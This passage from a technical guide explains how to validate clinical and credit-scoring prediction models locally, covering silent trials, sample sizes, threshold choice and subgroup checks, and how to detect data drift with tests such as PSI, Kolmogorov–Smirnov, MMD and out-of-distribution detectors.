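Two reasonable-looking tests of the first Epic model gave very different results. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, well below the range Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

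According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when doctors intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored scores that came after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

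Even a good automatic definition misses some cases. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients who had a culture and antibiotics, so if the model correctly flags a septic patient whom nobody treats, that counts as a false alert. Doctors should therefore read a sample of full patient records, including some without alerts.

### The silent trial

In a *silent trial*, or shadow mode, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Testing the model on past records is a weaker check because those records have often been cleaned and completed, whereas live data can arrive late or in a different format.

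*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial, where no child's treatment depended on its predictions. The team found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After the team corrected these problems, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two sets of silent trial data.

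Hiding the scores also keeps them from affecting the outcome data. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, those orders can make the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues could not rule this out, because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and switched from version 1 to version 2 without a silent period. But they found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which makes a large effect unlikely.

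*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare. A hospital therefore has to write its own plan. The plan should state the dates, how the outcome is defined, who may see the scores and which results would lead the hospital to reject the model.

### How many cases a test needs

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it. Septic patients are scarcer, so the trial's length depends on how long it takes to find 100 of them. A hospital with an incidence of 7% needs about 1,400 encounters (100 / 0.07), and one with an incidence of 2% needs 5,000. At 100 encounters a day, the trial would take about two weeks in the first hospital and seven in the second.

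A hundred cases still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the model catches 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for measures that depend on a threshold. For sensitivity s and outcome frequency p, the number of encounters N is

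N = s(1 − s) / (SE² × p)

where SE is the standard error the hospital will accept. An interval of 55% to 65% requires a standard error of about 0.0255, and so about 370 septic patients. That means 5,300 encounters at 7% incidence and 18,400 at 2%.

Testing calibration can require still more data. Riley and colleagues simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model on 100 patients at a time, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, estimates of the true risk ranged from 0% to about 30%. A test that small could lead to a good model being rejected or a bad one accepted. The researchers calculated that 347 patients would be enough to estimate the model's AUROC. Estimating its *calibration slope*, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, would require 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated.

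All these calculations start from a guess about the model's performance, which is what the test is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the single guess with a range of plausible values and find the sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a sufficiently narrow interval. They can also estimate how much a larger sample would improve the decision about whether to use the model. The improvement is small if the hospital is already sure to reject it. In their COVID-19 example, choosing the sample size to support this decision required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

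### Measuring discrimination and calibration

Local tuning did not even out the results of version 2 at the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

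The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis present on arrival is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, so the lower results there fit the pattern in the earlier nine-hospital study. The study did not include an untuned version of the model, so it can't show how much the tuning helped.

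Version 2 was clearly better than version 1. On the same encounters, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at the same sensitivity. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites fell from 0.19 to 0.10 with version 2.

Teams also have to decide whether to evaluate the model once per stay or hour by hour. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and most studies use only the highest score from each stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested an untuned version 2 silently at three Boston-area hospitals and reported an AUROC of 0.86 with this method. The AUROC was only 0.62 when the scores were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

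The higher figure is partly an artefact. The analysis took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for septic patients, and from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignored early false alerts in patients who became septic much later. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left little time for a false alert. A hospital that wants to know what its nurses will experience should use the hour-by-hour result.

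The team checks calibration by comparing the number of predicted cases with the number observed, first for all patients and then for those at low, medium and high predicted risk. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk. The hospital has to work out from its own data how often patients in each score range develop sepsis.

### Setting the threshold

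Michigan's data covered 32,642 encounters over four months, including 1,345 with sepsis. At Michigan's threshold of 14, the model caught about 807 of the sepsis cases and raised false alerts in about 5,300 other encounters, or roughly 50 flagged encounters a day in all. If Michigan had instead copied Emory's threshold of 37, and this had cut sensitivity to 40%, for example, the model would have missed another 269 septic patients. Staff might have been pleased with the higher threshold, because they would have seen fewer false alerts and had no sign of the missed cases.

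If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold, it would have caught more than 60% of its septic patients but also generated many more alerts. Copying a threshold is especially risky when the model is tuned at each site, because the same score may then correspond to a different risk.

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold caught 62% of cases at the Boston-area hospitals, and would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. The hospital should decide how many alerts its staff can answer and how many missed cases it can accept, then use the first part of the silent trial to choose a suitable threshold. It should check that threshold on the later part, since a threshold usually performs slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

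### Checking subgroups

A threshold can work well for a hospital's patients overall but poorly for some of them. The Boston-area study reported results by age, using a threshold of 25 for all ages.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 of 7,647 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 of 16,485 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 of 7,808 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

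The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis, and it raised a false alert for nearly a third of the older patients without it. The AUROC of 0.86 for all ages did not show that the model ranked older patients less accurately. False alerts were so rare among the young that the hospitals could lower the alert threshold for them without adding many false alerts. But there were only 54 sepsis cases in that group, so the model's true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, and the hospitals would need more data before changing the threshold.

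Results by sex and race were more even at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied. They found that the model's performance varied mostly with each group's sepsis rate, with no sign of a separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity.

Teams can also group patients by how closely they resemble those in the development data, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes. If the model performs poorly only on patients who differ from those in the development data, the team may want to limit who receives predictions. Poor performance on similar patients suggests a problem with the data or a real difference in risk.

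### Deciding whether to use the model

Whether a model is worth using depends on how a hospital weighs false alerts against true ones. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale:

Net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of patients with the outcome and w is the harm of one false alert relative to the benefit of one true alert. Without a model there are no alerts, so net benefit is zero.

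At Michigan, the model gave about 25 true alerts and 163 false ones per 1,000 encounters. If staff accept up to ten false alerts for each true one, w is 1/10 and the net benefit is 25 − 16, or about 9 true alerts per 1,000 encounters. If they accept only five, w is 1/5 and the net benefit is 25 − 33, or about −8. Oregon had about 38 true alerts and 112 false ones, so its net benefit at the stricter limit is about 16. Two hospitals that both set the limit at five could therefore rightly reach opposite decisions about the same model.

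Michigan could still try a higher threshold, which would probably improve the balance. It also has to compare version 2 with whatever it uses now. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site.

An alert helps little if staff already suspect sepsis. In the 2021 test of version 1, only 7% of septic patients were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics. Version 2 did better on this point. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 hours before staff first showed signs of suspecting sepsis at Emory, and 7.1 hours before at Michigan. Michigan had the lowest AUROC of the four systems but the longest warning time, so a hospital should measure both AUROC and warning time.

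Besides accepting or rejecting the model, a hospital can, for example, use it only in the emergency department, or repair a faulty data feed and repeat the silent trial.

### Sepsis Watch, a model that kept its accuracy

Some models transfer well. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, using 2014 and 2015 data from its own hospital in North Carolina. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it without tuning it to local data, on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio.

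| Emergency department | Sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.6 | Correct alerts at 0.6 | Sensitivity if 20% of alerts must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 20% | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 13% | 27% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 18% | 61% |

A single threshold gave similar sensitivity at every site, unlike the thresholds for the Epic model. But Green had the lowest share of correct alerts, despite having the highest AUROC, because sepsis was rare there. If Green's staff required one alert in five to be correct, they would miss nearly three-quarters of cases. Local validation was still needed to reveal this problem.

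Valan and colleagues credit the diversity of the training data, since 30% of the Duke patients were Black. Other explanations seem at least as likely. The test covered only emergency departments and the first 36 hours of each encounter, when the Epic model also seems to do best. It used an outcome definition from earlier work on the model, so the definition did not change with the site. That definition relies on temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the model receives the same kinds of data. The link between successive readings of this kind probably varies less between hospitals than doctors' habits do.

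All four departments also belong to one health system, so they probably differ less than Michigan and MetroHealth do. The test used past records, and the research team included staff from Duke. The results are good evidence that a sepsis model can move between emergency departments without retraining, but don't show how well one would work on the wards of a referral hospital. Valan and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a silent trial involving front-line staff before it sets the threshold.

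### Out-of-time and out-of-portfolio tests in banking

Banks use two similar tests. In an *out-of-time test*, a bank builds a model on loans from earlier years and tests it on later ones. In an *out-of-portfolio test*, it leaves a whole product, region or acquired lender out of the training data and tests the model on that portfolio, which is the same method as leave-one-site-out testing.

A random split misleads banks for the same reason it misleads hospitals. Loans granted in the same month face the same interest rates and job market. A random split puts some of them in training and others in the test, so the model never has to predict defaults in an economy it has not seen. An out-of-time test, which uses loans from a later period, is more demanding only if conditions changed in that period. A test on two calm years reveals little about how the model would perform in a recession.

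Suppose a bank wants to use its credit card model on the personal loans of a lender it has just bought. The most relevant test runs the model on that lender's most recent loans with known outcomes, using only the information available on the day of each application. If default means serious arrears within 12 months, the newest usable loans are a year old. At a default rate of 1%, the bank needs about 10,000 loans to find 100 defaults.

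The bank can also run the new model silently on current applications while the old one makes the decisions. Within days, this can reveal missing fields, wrong units and an unexpected share of applicants above the risk limit. Evidence about defaults takes at least a year to collect, and it covers only applicants the old model accepted.

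## Detecting changes in the data a model receives

Outcomes such as loan defaults can become known long after a prediction, so monitoring a model's inputs can reveal a shift much earlier than monitoring outcomes. The usual tool is a *two-sample test*, which compares recent data with a reference sample and estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

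### Choosing the reference, window and level

Data from a site's own silent trial usually make a better reference than the training data. If a hospital's patients have always differed from the developer's, a comparison with the training data will raise an alarm on the first day, even though nothing has changed. The reference should cover a full year if possible, because otherwise an ordinary flu season will look like a shift.

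A team can compare each month's data with a fixed reference period or with the month before. A moving reference can hide slow change. If the average age of a hospital's patients rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every month, each monthly comparison shows almost no change, although the average has moved by 1.2 standard deviations after a year. A fixed reference reveals the full change but eventually becomes outdated. Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, used 2015 as the fixed baseline for loan data that run to 2024. Over such a long period some difference is almost certain, and a bank would also need to know when it arose. Running both comparisons takes little extra work.

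A longer window of recent data makes small shifts easier to detect but delays the alarm. It also dilutes a sudden change with earlier data. If a laboratory feed breaks on the 24th of a 30-day month, the fault affects less than a quarter of that month's data. A simple daily check for missing values, wrong units and impossible readings will find such a fault sooner than a monthly statistical test.

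The team can test for changes in the inputs, the model's score or, for a neural network, the internal representation, meaning the numbers the network computes from an image before it gives an answer. Testing each input shows which one changed. Testing the score takes one test instead of dozens, but opposite changes can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one input moves applicants towards lower risk and another towards higher risk, so the average predicted risk hardly changes. It also recommends testing inputs before and after the bank groups them into brackets. Incomes can drift towards the edge of a bracket for months before any applicant's score changes.

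### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used of these measures in banking. The bank sorts the reference data into bins, such as risk bands, and calculates the share of cases in each. If q is a bin's share in the reference and p its share in the recent data, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

| Risk band | Reference (q) | Recent (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
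|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |

The total is about 0.23. By convention, banks take no action below 0.10, investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who did not derive them from a sample size or a defined amount of change.

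The PSI does not depend on the order of the bins. If the recent shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% instead, it would still be 0.23, although the borrowers would have become riskier rather than safer. It also does not detect movement within a bin, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two samples. Merging bins solves the last problem, as does using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

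### How much of a PSI is noise

Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use the result that, with B bins and samples of n and m cases, a PSI with no underlying change approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Its average is therefore

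(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

When there is no shift, the population stability index has an expected value of about 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 for ten bins and 100 cases in each sample. By the same approximation, about 83% of such comparisons would exceed 0.10 and about 19% would exceed 0.25.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu also simulated a real shift, moving the average of a normally distributed quantity by a quarter of a standard deviation. With ten equally filled bins, the true PSI of this shift is about 0.06. The last column of the table gives their results for a test that sets its alarm level using the chi-square distribution. The other columns follow from the formula.

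| Cases in each sample | Average PSI, no shift | Above 0.10, no shift | Above 0.10 after the shift | Shift detected by a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 77% | 32% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 2% | 51% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | Almost never | 17% | 96% |

A threshold of 0.10 on the population stability index gives many false alarms in small samples, but in large ones it misses shifts that a proper statistical test would nearly always find, because 0.10 corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. The 0.25 threshold corresponds to about half. A bank that relies on these thresholds in effect assumes that smaller shifts don't matter, which may or may not be true of its portfolio.

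In the same study, Karasan and Hekimoğlu give 0.0991 as the 5% critical value in an example with ten bins and 1,000 borrowers, which could be mistaken for support for the customary threshold. But their formula gives about 0.034, and their detection rate of 96% fits only that lower figure. They advise using these critical values only when each sample has at least 400 cases and every bin has at least five expected cases.

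Potgieter and colleagues found a similar problem with the 0.25 threshold when they treated the reference as exact, so that only the recent sample added noise. With 50 borrowers, ten bins and no shift, 24% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for rebuilding the model. When the true PSI was 0.10, 55% exceeded it with 50 borrowers and 0.03% with 500. A shift of that size does not justify a rebuild under the bank's own rule, so the result with 500 borrowers is correct, but banks with small portfolios would often rebuild models needlessly.

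### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not need bins. Let F(x) be the share of cases at or below a value x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

D = maximum over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the PSI example, the two lowest bands contain 50% of reference cases and 70% of recent ones. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so D is 0.20. For continuous data, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) by chance in 5% of comparisons, where n and m are the sample sizes. That limit is 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample and 0.06 with 1,000.

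The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is less sensitive to changes at the extremes of a distribution than in the middle. This is a weakness in medicine, where a few very high lactate readings can matter most. The Anderson–Darling test gives the extremes more weight. The KS test also doesn't suit categories without a natural order, such as whether a customer applied online or in a branch.

In very large samples, the KS test flags trivial differences. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

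A team can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much change it will tolerate and testing whether the change exceeds that limit. Potgieter and colleagues do this with a chi-square statistic, the sum of (p − q)²/q over all bins. The bank chooses δ, the largest change it will tolerate in any bin's share. It can relate δ to money because the portfolio's average default rate can then change by at most δ times the sum of the bins' default rates. If δ is one percentage point and the bins' default rates add up to 40%, the average default rate can change by at most 0.4 percentage points.

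However, their recommended formula for δ weakens this idea because the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, the tolerance is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five bins but only 0.15 percentage points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins. A large bank would again get alarms about tiny changes, so it should instead base δ on the change in losses it can accept.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

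PSI and KS usually examine one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, half of a lender's applicants might be young and half might have high incomes, both last year and this year. If most of the high earners were older last year and most are young this year, separate tests on age and income would not detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It starts from a *kernel*, a function that gives 1 for two identical cases and almost 0 for two very different ones:

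k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the recent data − 2 × average k between them

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To test whether 0.12 is unusual, the team pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 1%.

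In principle, this test can detect any difference between two distributions, but it can miss a change in one input when dozens of others are unchanged, especially if σ is poorly chosen. It also doesn't show which input changed. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases, although approximate versions can handle much larger datasets.

### A classifier that tells old data from new

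Another approach is to train a classifier to tell recent cases from reference cases. The team labels reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, trains the classifier on half of the data, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 200 test cases, half of them recent, it would need at least 115 correct answers to show a difference at the 5% level.

A doctor or loan officer can often recognise what changed by looking at the recent cases that the classifier identifies most confidently. But training the classifier uses up data, and one that is too simple will miss complicated differences. The team must also leave out dates and record numbers, which would let the classifier identify recent cases every time.

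Such columns can cause other tests to fail too. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) monitored an e-commerce table of 137.5 million rows with columns resembling identifiers. A KS test on each column raised an alarm at every point, both before and after they introduced a change.

### How many cases each test needs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the first broad comparison of these tests for modern image classifiers. They altered two standard image collections in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one class, and counted how often each test detected the shift at the 5% level. To test many dimensions, they ran a KS test on each and corrected for the number of tests.

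| What they compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Images | Old-or-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing the outputs of the model already in use worked best, and it needs no extra model. The classifier trained to tell old data from new did badly with few images but caught up when given more. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected faint noise only 10% of the time.

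Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and obtained similar results, with average differences of three to five percentage points. Their results also show that some tests can miss images altered slightly to fool a classifier, which is a danger for armed forces. KS tests on the pixels of one collection detected none of these shifts with 1,000 images, and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% across both collections. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against a determined attacker, who could also try to keep the outputs looking normal.

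### False alarms

Suppose a hospital tests 50 independent inputs for changes every day, each at the 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of a day without any alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The hospital would get at least one false alarm on about 92% of days, and an average of 2.5 a day. Real inputs are often correlated, which tends to concentrate the alarms on fewer days but doesn't change the average.

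The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so it flags an input only if its p-value is 0.1% or lower. This cuts the chance of any false alarm on a given day to about 5%, but real shifts must be larger to be detected. The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, the third with 0.3% and so on, then flags every input up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.04%, 0.15% and 0.28% and no later one passes, Bonferroni flags one input and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking data, recommends Bonferroni if a change in any one input would call for action, and the less strict kind of correction for finding out which inputs changed.

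Neither prevents false alarms from accumulating when the test is run every day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is still about 78%.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms in simulated months of daily monitoring. It used a public dataset on adults' incomes with 14 inputs, and drew each day's batch from the same population as the reference data. The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm.

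| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS | MMD | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PSI result is consistent with the formula, which implies that PSI is less reliable on small samples. A hospital with 50 admissions a day should therefore calculate PSI on at least a week of data.

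The KS results are harder to interpret because they show false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, whereas fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 15. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. The software had probably already applied a correction in the standard version. The study is therefore good evidence about PSI in small batches but doesn't show how much a correction helps.

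Singh also added a real shift by raising people's ages by up to 20 years. KS detected it on up to 90% of the affected days and the classifier on up to 46%, while MMD detected almost nothing. Only one of the 14 inputs had changed, which favours a test like KS that examines each input separately.

Testing after every new case makes false alarms even more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied an ordinary 5% test to a rolling window of language model evaluations and repeated it at each observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some of the alarms came before the change. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) explains that the usual corrections do not directly fix this because successive windows overlap and the number of tests is not known in advance. It instead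 uses simulation to set an alarm threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving period.

A hospital can use its own reference data to set its alarm thresholds. It builds many simulated months by sampling from the reference data, runs its whole monitoring plan on each, and raises the thresholds until only one simulated month in 20 contains an alarm. Sampling complete patient records preserves the correlations between inputs. If the data change with the day of the week, the hospital should sample whole days or weeks instead.

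*Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of a false alarm however often the team checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets that the data have changed, with a starting balance of 1. The bets are set so that the balance isn't expected to grow if nothing has changed. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20 (5%), so the team can check it after every case and raise an alarm at 20. In the experiments in *What Changed?* (2026), a test of this kind gave no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect real changes. The guarantee lasts only until an alarm, after which the team resets the test. To keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5% over the model's whole life, the team must divide that 5% among the successive runs of the test.

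Reducing false alarms generally slows detection, as *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes in its review of the field. A team should therefore choose its false-alarm rate according to how disruptive a false alarm would be. False alarms can be fairly frequent if they only send an analyst to check a data feed, but they should be rare if they switch off a sepsis model.

### Flagging single inputs

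Two-sample tests need a batch of cases, but *out-of-distribution detection* scores each case individually, so a doctor or drone operator can treat an unfamiliar one with caution. Most methods base the score on confidence, distance or density.

Confidence methods use the model's own output to flag unfamiliar inputs. For example, the system flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is only 40%. These methods are quick and need no extra training, but they fail when the model gives a high probability to the wrong class.

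Distance methods compare the model's internal representation of an input with its representations of the reference cases. One version averages the distances to the ten nearest reference cases. Another, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how far the input lies from the reference average and adjusts for how much each dimension normally varies. These methods fail if the representation doesn't capture the unfamiliar feature. All distances also tend to become similar when the representation has thousands of dimensions.

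Density methods estimate how common each kind of representation z is in the reference data, then flag those in sparse regions. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the reference as several bell-shaped clusters, such as day and night images, and scores an input by

E(z) = −ln [sum over clusters of φ × N(z; μ, Σ)]

where φ is a cluster's share of the data, N is the normal density, and μ and Σ are the cluster's centre and spread. A high E means an unusual input. The estimate is only as good as the reference, so if nobody collected images at dusk, ordinary dusk images may get high scores.

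Each method needs a threshold for flagging an input, and teams often set it so that the system flags 5% of familiar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most flags are false, as with sepsis alerts. For example, if 1% of a drone's images are unfamiliar and the detector catches 60% of them, only about 11% of its flags are correct.

Detectors usually do better on inputs completely unlike the training data than on those that closely resemble it. If a model was trained on adult chest X-rays, a photograph of a cat is easy to detect, but it is much harder to detect a child's chest X-ray, which the model is far more likely to receive by mistake in a hospital.

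In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one public collection of aerial images, of the kind a drone might collect, and tested them on similar collections. These contained the same classes, such as beaches, but the images were taken in different places and in different ways. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections.

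Six single-image detectors separated the old collection from the new one with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. When set to recognise 95% of one group, they wrongly assigned 83% to 88% of the other group to it. Almansour and Tonguz do not specify which group they treated as positive, so the detectors either flagged more than four-fifths of familiar images while catching 95% of new ones, or accepted more than four-fifths of new images while keeping 95% of familiar ones.

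Even a perfect detector would have been of limited use here, because the network still classified 84% of the new images correctly. A system that flagged every new image would have given a human reviewer about five correct answers for every wrong one.

Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images detected the shift more reliably, and the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16. But the published detection rates cover only windows of shifted images, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The rates do not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms on unshifted images.

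Window tests also take longer than the single-image detectors, which needed between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds per image. A drone that analyses one image a second and flies at 15 metres a second covers almost a kilometre before it fills a window of 64 images. For known hazards such as snow, operating limits that the crew can check by eye may give an earlier warning.

### Harmless changes and hidden failures

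All these methods monitor P(X), or something the model computes from X. They can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed, so neither an alarm nor the absence of one is enough to tell whether the model has become less accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs taken from another. Their tests for shift detected the change, but the classifier remained accurate. They even found a harmless shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

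One way to reduce such alarms is to monitor the model's uncertainty. In a method described by DataEval, the team calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −sum of p × ln p over the classes, and tests whether it has risen. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. This method avoids alarms about changes in lighting that don't affect the model's confidence, but it also misses changes that make the model confidently wrong.

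A small number of correct labels can help a team judge whether a detected shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the recent cases that a classifier trained to tell old data from new most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. A radiologist can label an image in minutes, but a bank has to wait to find out whether a new loan will default.

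Failures that leave the inputs unchanged are more dangerous than those that alter them. Pullu and colleagues tested 20 artificial data streams, in five families, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), stayed the same while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changed. The population stability index (PSI) and the other tests that examined each input separately detected nothing in four of the families. They did detect a change in the fifth, where a fault in the data generator had also altered another column. Four tests that examined inputs and outcomes together detected the change in every family, but a hospital or bank can use them only once it has the outcomes. Because inputs alone can't reveal a change in P(Y|X), methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes have to make assumptions about it.

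In lending, a recession can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a bank's applicants have the same incomes, debts and payment records as last year, but job losses raise the default rate in every risk band to twice what the model predicts. The PSI of every input and of the score stays close to zero. The bank's losses from defaults double, and a larger sample of applications would not have revealed the problem sooner.

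## Tracking performance when outcomes arrive late or never

Tests on inputs cannot show whether a model's predictions are still correct, so a team also has to track performance. This is hard when outcomes arrive late, stay unknown for some people, or change because staff acted on the prediction.

### Delayed, selective and altered outcomes

A bank must wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults within 12 months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at days or weeks for card fraud, 12 to 36 months for credit scoring and months to years in healthcare. If a credit model starts to fail in January, the bank may keep making bad loans for a year before the first complete results arrive.

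Outcomes are also *selective*, because a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 700, and 35 of those default. The default rate among all applicants could be anything from 3.5%, if none of the other 300 would have defaulted, to 33.5%, if all of them would. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates narrower bounds by limiting how much people without a known outcome can differ from similar people with one. For example, accepted applicants whose records resemble those of the rejected group might default at a rate of 12%. If the lender assumes that the true rate for rejected applicants is between two-thirds and one and a half times that figure, the overall rate is between 5.9% and 8.9%. The lender cannot confirm this assumption from its data, so it should report the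 bounds for several different assumptions.

The third obstacle is that people act on predictions. Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and treatment prevents this in half of the flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
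| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 850 | 40 of 850 |
| Correct alerts (PPV) | 40% | 20% |
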